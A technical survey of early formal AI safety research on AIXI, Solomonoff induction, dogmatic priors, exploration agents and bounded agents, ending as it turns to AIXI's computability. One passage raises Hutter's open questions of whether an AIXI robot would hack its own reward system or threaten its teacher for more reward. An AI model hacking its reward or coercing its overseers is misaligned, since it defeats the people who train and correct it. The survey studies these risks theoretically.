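# Early formal AI safety research on bounded agents: AIXI, resource-limited machines and game-theoretic models

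## The background: agents, computation and games

Early formal AI safety research on bounded agents is mathematical work, most of it from about 2010 to 2016, on how very capable artificial agents would behave and what could go wrong with them. Nobody at the time had a general-purpose AI system to test, so researchers wrote exact definitions of agents and proved theorems about them. The best known is AIXI, a universal learner that no computer can run. Others are versions of AIXI with limited computing time, and players in games who lose utility for the computation they use or who submit programs that can read one another. In this literature, a bounded agent is one with limited time or memory for its decisions. AIXI has no such limit and serves as the ideal for comparison.

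This research takes its model of an agent from reinforcement learning, its notion of a hypothesis from the theory of computation, and its treatment of multiple agents from game theory.

### Agents and environments

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a minimal notion of an agent as something that acts and observes. In each time cycle k, the agent sends an action a_k to its environment, and the environment returns a percept e_k, which consists of an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. For a robot, the action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. Rewards can be scarce. Hutter gives the example of a chess player who receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

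The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns a next action to every possible history. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one of the later papers in this line, identifies the agent with its policy. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept, given the history and the latest action. The agent and the environment interact only through actions and percepts. The agent's own computation is assumed to happen outside the environment, which causes problems later.

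Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment has a set of recurring states and that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property). Hutter's early paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* drops both assumptions, and does not assume that the agent can observe everything relevant. A percept as rich as a video image normally occurs only once in an agent's lifetime, so the agent cannot learn just by counting what followed the same situation in the past.

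If an agent runs for m cycles in an environment μ, the value of a policy is its expected total reward. This is the average of r_1 + … + r_m over all possible sequences of percepts, with each sequence weighted by its probability under μ given the actions the policy would choose. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

An agent's best first action can depend on how long it lives. Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin flip. The right button gives no reward, but pressing it guarantees that the left button will give a reward of 3 in the next cycle. If the agent lives for one cycle, the expected reward is 0.5 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, so left is the best action. If it lives for two cycles, the expected total is 1 for pressing left twice and 3 for pressing right and then left, so right is the best first action.

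All of this assumes that the agent's designer knows μ. When μ is unknown, the Bayesian approach is to take a class of candidate environments, give each candidate ν a positive weight w_ν, and have the agent maximise expected reward under their weighted average, written ξ. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate had assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights, so candidates that predicted badly lose weight relative to the others. The method doesn't specify which environments belong in the class or how much weight each should start with. This literature takes its answer from the theory of computation.

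### What machines can and cannot compute

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936 to make the idea of a mechanical procedure exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines a Turing machine as having a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or carries one symbol. At each step the machine scans one square. It then uses a finite table of rules to determine, from the current state and the scanned symbol alone, what to print on the square, which way to move and which state to enter. Two rules are enough to print 010101… forever: in state 1, the machine prints 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2, it prints 1, moves right and enters state 1.

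Since the table is finite, it can be written as a string of symbols on another machine's tape. Turing used this fact to design a universal machine. It keeps the rules of some machine T on one part of its tape and a running record of T's configuration on another. It looks up the rule that applies, writes down the next configuration, and repeats. Given the right program, this one machine can do whatever any Turing machine does. Most computer scientists accept Turing's thesis that his machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Tamburrini (1998) explains in *Turing machines* that, if the thesis is true, a proof that no Turing machine can calculate some function sets an absolute limit on computing agents.

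The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a program H could always decide this correctly, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H outputs yes and stopping at once if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Turing's original argument is also self-referential, but it concerns whether a machine will go on printing digits forever. We can see that a program stops by running it until it does, but there is no general method for establishing that a program still running after a billion steps will never stop.

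A program can solve an intractable problem, but it takes far too long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that complexity theorists count a problem as feasible if the number of steps needed to solve it grows like a polynomial (such as n² or n³) in the size of the input. For many problems, every known method is a brute-force search through a number of cases that grows exponentially.

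Planning by exhaustive search in the agent model is computable but intractable. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, there are 4^m histories of length m, or about 1.6 × 10^60 at 100 cycles. A computer that checked a billion billion histories a second would need more than 10^24 times the age of the universe to check them all. The calculation is still finite, so a Turing machine, which has unlimited tape and time, would finish it. AIXItl, the variant of AIXI with a cap on computing time, is also computable but intractable, whereas AIXI itself is uncomputable.

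### Program length and Solomonoff's prior

Computer programs also supply a measure of simplicity. A program of perhaps a hundred bits can print a million digits of the form 0101…, while a million digits from fair coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. The length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov.

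Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop from which historians usually date the field of AI, turned this into a probability assignment. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the most intuitive version of the definition. Feed a universal machine with fair coin flips in place of a program. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability ½ multiplied by itself n times, so it contributes 2^−n, and

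M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. A program here ends with the last bit that the machine has read by the time x is complete. No program for x is then the beginning of another, and the sum cannot exceed 1.

Prediction works by eliminating programs that contradict the data and giving more weight to shorter programs among the rest. If only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and they predict different next digits, their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−12. That is a ratio of four to one, so the shorter program's prediction gets probability 0.8. If the next digit contradicts that prediction, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one gets all the weight. Hutter describes the scheme as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Ockham's preference for the simplest.

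The same construction also applies to environments. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a computable environment as a machine that takes actions as input and produces percepts as output. Giving every n-bit environment program the weight 2^−n produces the universal prior over environments that AIXI uses.

Three features of the prior matter for the later results:

- It is uncomputable. To calculate M(x) exactly one would need to know which of the programs still running will at some point print x, and that is the halting problem again. Longer and longer runs yield better and better lower bounds on M(x), but never a guarantee of how close they are.
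- It depends on the choice of universal machine. If machine U can imitate machine V with the help of a translation program of c bits, then every hypothesis has at least 2^−c times the weight on U that it has on V. Solomonoff priors therefore differ from one another only by a constant factor. Over a long run of data the factor ceases to matter for prediction. It need not be small, though: a translator of 100 bits allows a factor of 2^100, and on short histories two universal machines can give very different predictions.
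- Its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Some programs print x and then nothing further, so the weights of "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1" may fall short of the weight of x. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. One can rescale it into an ordinary probability distribution, or leave the gap and interpret it, as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* does.

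The constant factor also gives the prior its strength. M assigns some fixed positive weight to whatever computable process produces the data, and Solomonoff used this to prove that the total expected error of his predictions stays below a bound set by the complexity of that process. The proof assumes that the predictor does not influence the data. An agent's actions affect what it observes, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to agents.

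### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

An environment, as defined above, follows a fixed rule. When the environment contains other agents who choose based on what they expect the first agent to do, researchers usually use game theory. A game specifies the players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the example to which this literature returns most often. Two players each choose, without knowledge of the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) writes T for the payoff to a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator, and requires only that T > R > P > S. With the conventional values 5, 3, 1 and 0 the game looks like this, Row's payoff first:

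| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. Here defection is the best response to any strategy. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q from cooperation and 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1 from defection, so defection is better by q + 1, which is positive for every q.

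A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since a player who switches to defection alone rises from 3 to 5. Both players would still prefer 3 each to 1 each, so a stable outcome can be bad for everyone. Some games have no equilibrium unless players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice loses to some reply, and in the only equilibrium both players pick each move with probability one third.

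The question of limited reasoning came up almost as soon as the Prisoner's Dilemma did. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. In theory, both should defect in every round. The last round is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so both defect there, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The colleagues did not play that way, and John Nash, in comments that Flood printed in his report, pointed out that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves.

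### The researchers and their method

Hutter, who was at the Australian National University and ETH Zürich when he wrote his 2012 survey, had developed the theory of AIXI in a series of papers and a 2005 book. Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis used the theory to define a universal measure of intelligence. Hutter wanted a mathematical theory of general intelligence, but he also asked what an AIXI-driven robot would do if someone let it loose in society, including whether it would hack its own reward system, threaten its teacher to get more reward, improve itself or choose to die. He called most of these questions essentially unexplored and stressed that they can be analysed mathematically because the agent is completely formal. Mark Ring, Laurent Orseau, Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard took up such questions in papers published in 2011 and 2012.

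Another source of the work was a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. According to Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the institute later turned from building advanced AI to the safety problems such a system would pose, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Burden places this history in a wider move, during the 2000s, from speculation about machine intelligence to arguments framed in decision theory and Bayesian probability.

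The game-theoretic models came from a different line of research. Economists had studied players with limited computing power since Herbert Simon wrote on the subject in 1955. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), each player chooses a Turing machine, and payoffs depend on how much computation the machines use. Halpern and Pass are computer scientists at Cornell University, and their first draft dates from 2007. They said they wanted to explain behaviour that standard theory gets wrong, such as cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, and to help design mechanisms and cryptographic protocols. Although they were not working on AI safety, their models belong in this history because they address a question that AIXI leaves out, which is what it is rational to do when computation lowers an agent's payoff.

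Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) gave the safety researchers' method its name in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*. Luke Muehlhauser was then MIRI's director. He and Hibbard write that AI safety engineering at the time consisted mostly of testing and of formal methods, which prove that a given program meets its specification. Both need an existing system to work on. The paper proposes to complement them by predicting the hazardous properties of broad classes of future agents from the agents' mathematical structure. The researcher defines a class by its decision rule, such as maximising expected reward from an environment the agent must learn about, and then derives what any member of the class would do in a given situation. If the proof uses only the decision rule and the stated assumptions, the result holds for every such agent, however its builders program it.

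Eric Drexler used the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of devices that physical law allows but nobody can yet build. Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite as examples the theory of spaceflight before Sputnik and Turing's 1930s account of computers. They admit that they stretch the term, since models like AIXI may never lead to a useful design. A closer precedent is Butler Lampson's theoretical work of 1973 on the confinement problem (how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles), which alerted computer security researchers to a difficulty they then studied. Researchers came to disagree about whether AIXI is a good enough model for this purpose. Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude the original AIXI from exploratory engineering because it is uncomputable. They rely instead on variants that assume an environment with finite information and that a computer could in principle run, and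 they maintain that the safety results they describe do not depend on infinite computation.

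## AIXI: how it chooses actions and in what sense it is optimal

AIXI chooses actions to maximise expected total reward, using the universal prior over environments to calculate the expectation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) first defines an agent called AIμ for an environment μ that its designer knows completely. AIμ follows the policy with the highest expected reward in μ, so it is optimal by definition. Hutter then obtains AIXI by replacing μ with the universal mixture ξ, a weighted average of all computable environments, and changing nothing else. AIXI therefore needs no advance knowledge of its environment. Much of the later theory concerns how much of AIμ's optimality AIXI retains.

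Hutter presents AIXI more as a definition of the AI problem than as a design for a machine. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial because the rules define exactly what counts as winning. Nobody has stated the problems of driving a car or surviving in the wild that exactly, so the same power would not make them trivial. Hutter proposes AIXI as an exact statement that covers all of these problems.

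### Reading the formula from the inside out

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the definition in one line. With its last factor written separately as W, the action in cycle k is

a_k = argmax over a_k of [ Σ over e_k of … [ max over a_m of [ Σ over e_m of (r_k + … + r_m) × W ] ] … ]

W = the sum of 2^−ℓ(q) over all programs q for which U(q, a_1 … a_m) = e_1 … e_m

Here m is the last cycle of the agent's life, U is a universal machine, and "argmax" means the action that gives the largest value.

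W is the total weight of one complete lifetime of m actions and m percepts. The first k − 1 of each have already happened and the rest are hypothetical. The machine U runs each program q with the actions as input, and q adds its usual weight, 2^−ℓ(q), to W if it outputs exactly these percepts. A program that would have produced a different percept in any past cycle adds nothing to any continuation. This elimination is AIXI's only learning mechanism, and Solomonoff's predictor uses it too.

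The bracket r_k + … + r_m is the reward still to come in that hypothetical life. Multiplying it by W and summing over all possible last percepts e_m gives an average weighted towards likelier percepts. The maximum over a_m then picks the best last action for each way the earlier cycles might have gone. The calculation repeats both steps for cycle m − 1 and so on back to the present. Averages and maxima alternate because the agent will see e_k before it chooses a_{k+1}. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions in advance. Chess programs search a tree of the same shape, but they use the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average over percepts.

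The weights in W do not add up to 1, and the formula does not rescale them. Rescaling would multiply the value of every available action by the same number, so it would not change which action has the highest value. Each program q is deterministic, but the sum also includes noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, such as programs that each contain a different series of coin flips.

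For example, suppose only two programs are consistent with the history and the agent has one cycle left, in which it can press a left or right button.

| | Length | 2^−ℓ(q) | Rescaled weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Program B | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Pressing left has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40. Pressing right has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. AIXI therefore presses right, even though program A, the more probable one, predicts a higher reward for left. If the reward is 0.4, that rules out program B, which predicted 1. Program A then has all the weight, and AIXI presses left in any further cycles.

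AIXI has no separate rule for exploration, because its formula already counts the value of information. Suppose left now pays 0.5 under both programs, while right pays 0.2 under A and 1 under B. Pressing right has an expected immediate payoff of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, 0.14 less than pressing left, but it reveals which program is true. An agent that knows the true program can expect 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 in each later cycle, 0.1 more than it would get by always pressing left. With two cycles left, the gain of 0.1 does not cover the loss of 0.14. With three, the gain is 0.2, so AIXI tries the right button first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the general point that AIXI explores because actions likely to reduce uncertainty about the environment have high expected reward in the long run.

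How much AIXI explores depends on how much future rewards count. Instead of a fixed lifetime m, many papers use discounting, in which a reward t cycles ahead counts only γ^t as much as a reward now, for some γ between 0 and 1. *From AGI to ASI* notes that a task with no fixed end has no single correct trade-off between early and late rewards, so someone has to choose one. With γ = 0.5, all future cycles together count as much as the present one. In the example above, the gain from trying the right button is then 0.1 and the loss is still 0.14, so AIXI presses left. Left gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, so the programs' weights do not change and AIXI presses left in every later cycle too. If program B is true, AIXI gets 0.5 per cycle forever when it could have had 1.

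AIXI is uncomputable because the universal prior is uncomputable. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at the right action that eventually settles, but it cannot tell when the guesses have settled. He therefore also devised AIXItl, a computable variant.

### The claims of optimality

The main claim of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* is an expectation that AIXI will turn out to be universally optimal. The paper also describes AIXI as parameter-free and as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. To support this, Hutter needed a demanding notion of optimality that some agent could still meet. No agent can be the best in every environment, because one environment may reward what another punishes. Researchers have tried several weaker notions.

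A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. AIXI has the highest possible weighted average performance over all environments, and every environment has positive weight. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would therefore have a higher average than AIXI, which is impossible.

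The same average gives a numerical measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter (2007) took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalised it as

Υ(π) = the sum of w_ν × V_ν(π) over all computable environments ν

where w_ν is the weight of ν under the universal prior and V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If A and B in the table above were the only environments and life lasted one cycle, the policy "press left" would have a Legg–Hutter intelligence of 0.40 and "press right" would have 0.52. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment pays 1 for ever whatever the agent does, and another pays 0 for ever. A very low score is also as hard to achieve as a very high one. The agent with the lowest score is an AIXI that minimises reward, and it has to predict its environment just as well as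 the original does.

AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence of any policy by definition, because the measure is expected reward under ξ and AIXI is the policy that maximises it. The claim is therefore only as strong as the case for using this average to measure intelligence.

While AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of how much reward that policy will bring is guaranteed to converge to the true value, and the total number of prediction errors is small. This guarantee, the counterpart of Solomonoff's theorem about prediction, holds only on-policy, meaning for the actions AIXI actually takes. In the example with γ = 0.5, AIXI's estimate for pressing left is exactly right at 0.5, but its estimate for pressing right stays at 0.36 forever, even if the true figure is 1.

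AIXI is not guaranteed to eventually do as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter called a policy self-optimising if its average reward approaches that of such an informed agent. He proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. The theorem gives no guarantee for the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising for that class. For example, it includes an environment where pressing left in the first cycle brings reward 1 forever and pressing right brings 0 forever, and another where these rewards are swapped. An informed agent gets 1 per cycle in both, but an uninformed agent has to choose without knowing which environment it is in, and in one of them its choice leaves it with 0 forever. Researchers call a situation with low reward and no way out a trap.

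Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement that does not count past mistakes against the agent. It compares the value of the agent's policy with the best value still attainable from the agent's current history, and requires the gap to shrink to zero in every environment in the class. The strong version requires the gap itself to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers had conjectured that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau refuted this in papers from 2010 and 2013, showing that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even in the weak sense.

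Optimality in every computable environment is difficult because an environment can change its behaviour at any time. A button that has given no reward for a thousand cycles might start to give one in cycle 1,001, and there is a computable environment for each cycle in which the rewards could start. To be optimal in all of them, an agent must keep returning to the button forever, sometimes for long stretches. AIXI returns only when it expects to gain more reward than it gives up, and at some point it stops. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. The theorem covers AIXI with any prior.

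A stronger result holds for narrower classes of environments. The Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the environment has recurring states that the agent can always return to and the agent's planning horizon grows without limit. Under these conditions, no action can trap the agent permanently, and future rewards always come to matter enough to justify further exploration.

### Priors that make AIXI fail

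Changing the universal machine alters Solomonoff's prior only by a constant factor, which stops mattering for prediction in the long run. Mathematicians call this kind of guarantee an invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, asked whether anything similar holds for AIXI, and they describe their results as entirely negative.

Their first construction, the indifference prior, applies to an AIXI with a fixed lifetime of m cycles and two possible actions. They build a universal machine on which every program must begin with an m-bit key. Where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All 2^m keys have the same length, so they get equal weight. Whatever the agent does, every sequence of actions is therefore equally likely to reach the environment.

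In the table's example, with a life of one cycle, program A now comes in two equally weighted copies. One gives a reward of 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, and the other swaps these rewards, so either button yields 0.45 on average. The two copies of program B average 0.5 for either button. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.46 for both left and right. The two actions are also tied at every point of a longer life, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

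This machine is artificial. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it has to be built for a particular lifetime, because the agent's later actions matter again if it lives longer than the key. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that prediction has a similar problem, since a Solomonoff predictor may also err throughout the first m bits if its shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits.

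The dogmatic prior is more troubling because it has no such time limit. Take any computable policy π, sensible or not. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, ν pays 0 for ever, which they call hell. They then form a new mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

for some small ε. It still gives positive weight to every computable environment, because ξ does, so ξ′ comes from a perfectly legitimate universal prior.

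If ε = 0.1, the weights of ν and ξ are 0.5 and 0.05, or about 0.909 and 0.091 after rescaling. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept can shift these weights. If the agent takes a different action, it gets 0 from then on under ν and at most 1, the highest possible value, under ξ. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091. Continuing with π is worth the same under ν and ξ, so if π has a value above 0.1 under the ordinary mixture, AIXI keeps following it. AIXI would abandon π only if the prospects under π became very poor, and until then it never observes that deviating is harmless.

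A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right. With a prior dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payoffs, AIXI can get stuck on any lever whose expected reward is not close to zero. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem in the prediction task, because threats about later rewards don't affect it.

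Leike and Hutter also calculated how much the dogmatic machine differs from an ordinary one. With ε = 0.1, a 4-bit translation program is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine, so no hypothesis loses more than a factor of 16 in weight. A predictor recovers quickly from a loss of that size because it receives the same data whatever it predicts. An agent's actions determine which data it receives, so the same 4-bit difference can permanently determine its behaviour, which is why no invariance theorem for AIXI is possible.

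One might try to exclude such machines by requiring short translation programs in both directions. Translating the other way takes roughly as many bits as describing the reference machine, π and ε, so this requirement would rule out dogmas about complicated policies, but not about simple ones such as always doing nothing. It also needs a reference machine to start from, so one would still have to choose a machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

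The same constructions undermine the optimality claims. If we fix the Legg–Hutter measure and give AIXI a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's score comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. If we fix AIXI instead, we can choose a measure that gives it a low score. Suppose the measure puts weight 0.999 on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other, and weight 0.001 on the ordinary mixture. This measure is still universal, but AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. For every computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives nearly the highest possible score, so Legg–Hutter intelligence is always relative to a machine.

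Pareto optimality does not depend on the choice of universal machine, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it. If a rival did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in some, the two would have to take different actions after some history. An environment can reproduce the percepts of that history, then give reward 1 for ever if the agent takes π's action and 0 for ever if it does not. This environment is computable, since its program only has to store a finite history and one action. The rival does worse in it than π does, which contradicts the assumption. Even a policy that acts at random, or one that always seeks the lowest reward, is therefore Pareto optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that Pareto optimality is useless as a standard for general agents.

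Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, with no remaining non-trivial optimality result that holds regardless of the choice of machine. They still allow that it may serve as a "gold standard". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* had given it that role, as the ideal for practical programs to approximate. The on-policy learning guarantee also still holds, so AIXI with a dogmatic prior predicts the results of its own narrow behaviour well.

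### Does a bad prior count against AIXI?

The behavior these theorems describe can also be seen as natural for any general agent. On this view, the dogmatic AIXI reasons well but starts with terrible information. A universal machine is in effect a language for describing environments, and an idea that is simple in one language may be complicated in another, so choosing a machine gives the agent some initial knowledge, good or bad. An agent whose information strongly indicates that an action leads to permanent ruin is right not to test it, just as a person with good reason to think a mushroom is deadly is right not to taste it.

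A trainer can also correct the bad information from outside, because AIXI learns from its history even when somebody else chose the actions. If the trainer overrides one action of a dogmatic AIXI and the next reward is not 0, that reward contradicts the environment ν, which loses all its weight. AIXI then continues with the ordinary mixture.

This is a good defence of AIXI's rationality, but it requires giving up the claim that AIXI is unbiased and has no parameters, because the machine is now a parameter that can determine everything. It also makes good behaviour depend on a trainer who knows which experiments are safe. It does not affect Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which holds for good priors as well as bad ones.

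### Adding exploration

Another response is to make the agent explore more than expected reward alone would justify. Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) behaves like AIXI most of the time but has phases in which it maximises expected information gain, regardless of how much reward it loses. It is weakly asymptotically optimal for every choice of universal machine, provided its planning horizon does not grow too fast. To achieve this, it has to take actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

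In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues use a less drastic method that William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future, and then draws again. In the earlier example where AIXI with γ = 0.5 never presses the right button, this agent draws program B one time in five and then presses right. A single press shows which program is true.

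The paper proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best attainable value goes to zero in every environment of the class. The idea behind the proof is that an environment that keeps its weight keeps being drawn, so the agent keeps trying the policy that is optimal in that environment. If the results contradicted the environment's predictions about that policy, its weight would fall. In the long run, the drawn environments' predictions of what their own best policies would earn are therefore almost always correct, and those policies are close to optimal in the true environment.

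The gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value is not guaranteed to go to zero with probability 1. In the counterexample, a detour never pays, but the agent has to keep trying it because the other environments it considers include ones in which the detour starts to pay after some date. Each time, after the first useless step, the agent is committed to a second. With γ = 0.9, its value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the best attainable. These attempts become rarer over time, but with probability 1 they never stop.

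Leike and colleagues also bound the agent's regret, the total reward it forgoes compared with the best policy chosen with knowledge of the environment. Under some conditions on discounting, the average regret per cycle goes to zero if the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can still obtain most of the value by switching to the optimal policy. This assumption excludes traps, and no such bound can hold without it.

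The paper warns that without that assumption, asymptotic optimality is a poor guide to safe behaviour. In a trap, all actions are equally bad, so all count as optimal, and an agent that has ruined its prospects still meets the standard. Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to investigate every trap, because the trap might contain something valuable.

Exploration can also be wasteful where it is safe, so AIXI's reluctance to explore is sometimes desirable. Suppose an agent faces 101 levers. The first always pays 0.99. One of the other hundred pays 1 and the rest pay 0, but the agent does not know which one pays 1. Over a hundred cycles, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever every time and loses 1 in total compared with an agent that knew the best lever. An agent using Thompson sampling always acts as if it knew which lever is best, so it tries about fifty levers before it finds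 the right one, and loses about 50.

Kim and Lee (2026) get a stronger guarantee in *A Model-Free Universal AI* with an agent called AIQI. AIXI and the other agents described above plan using hypotheses about the environment. AIQI has no model of the environment and predicts its own future reward directly. Given the history and a candidate action, it predicts the discounted reward over the next H cycles by Bayesian averaging over a class of reward predictors. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random.

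AIQI receives the training data for these predictions late, because it cannot observe the total reward over H cycles until those cycles are over. It therefore adds the observed totals to its record at intervals of at least H cycles, when all the rewards it needs are available.

Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance above zero, AIQI's settings can be chosen so that, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best attainable value eventually stays within that tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their theorem allows at most one random action in a thousand (τ ≤ 0.001). Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not rule this out, because AIQI randomises. Deterministic agents, including AIXI, cannot guarantee any tolerance below 0.25. The result also shows that an agent can be asymptotically optimal without a model of the world. Practical reinforcement learning often does without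 such a model too.

The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the class of predictors must include the correct one. This condition is demanding because the correct prediction depends on AIQI's later actions, which in turn depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee meet it with reflective oracles, a device from the theory of agents that predict one another. AIQI's random actions are no safer than other forms of exploration. Every action has a positive probability in every cycle, so AIQI will eventually take any fatal action that remains available.

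AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from somebody else's behaviour. In the two-button example from the background section, left gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin flip, and right gives nothing but guarantees 3 for pressing left in the next cycle. Suppose the history comes from a trainer who, after pressing right, presses left only one time in ten. The average reward over the two cycles that start with right is then only 0.3, while starting with left brings at least 0.5. AIQI predicts total reward from this record, so it starts by pressing left. AIXI uses the same record to work out how the buttons function, and presses right and then left. Kim and Lee prove more generally that, for some classes of environments and some past policies, a self-optimising policy exists but AIQI does not come close to being one. A trainer's history can correct a dogmatic prior in AIXI, but it can mislead AIQI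 until AIQI has gathered enough experience of its own.

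## Agents with limited computing time

AIXI's definition sets no limit on computing time. Before each action, the agent sums over every program and every possible future, and the environment does not change until the agent acts. A real machine has to act before it has finished every calculation that might help.

Researchers have added limits on computing time to the theory in very different ways. Hutter restricted his agent to choosing among programs below a certain length and running time. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), asked which program gets the best results on a given machine. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), worked out how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has had time to calculate. Game theorists lower a player's payoff according to how much computation the player uses. How much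 difference these limits make depends partly on how far AIXI exceeds what an ordinary computer can do.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks functions by how much help a machine would need to compute them. An ordinary program can compute the functions at level 1. It can only approach the level 2 functions, called limit-computable, through a series of guesses. Level 3 requires the same kind of guessing from a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Each higher level needs a stronger oracle.

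In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent can guide practice only if it is at level 2 or below, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything higher. They then work out which level AIXI is at.

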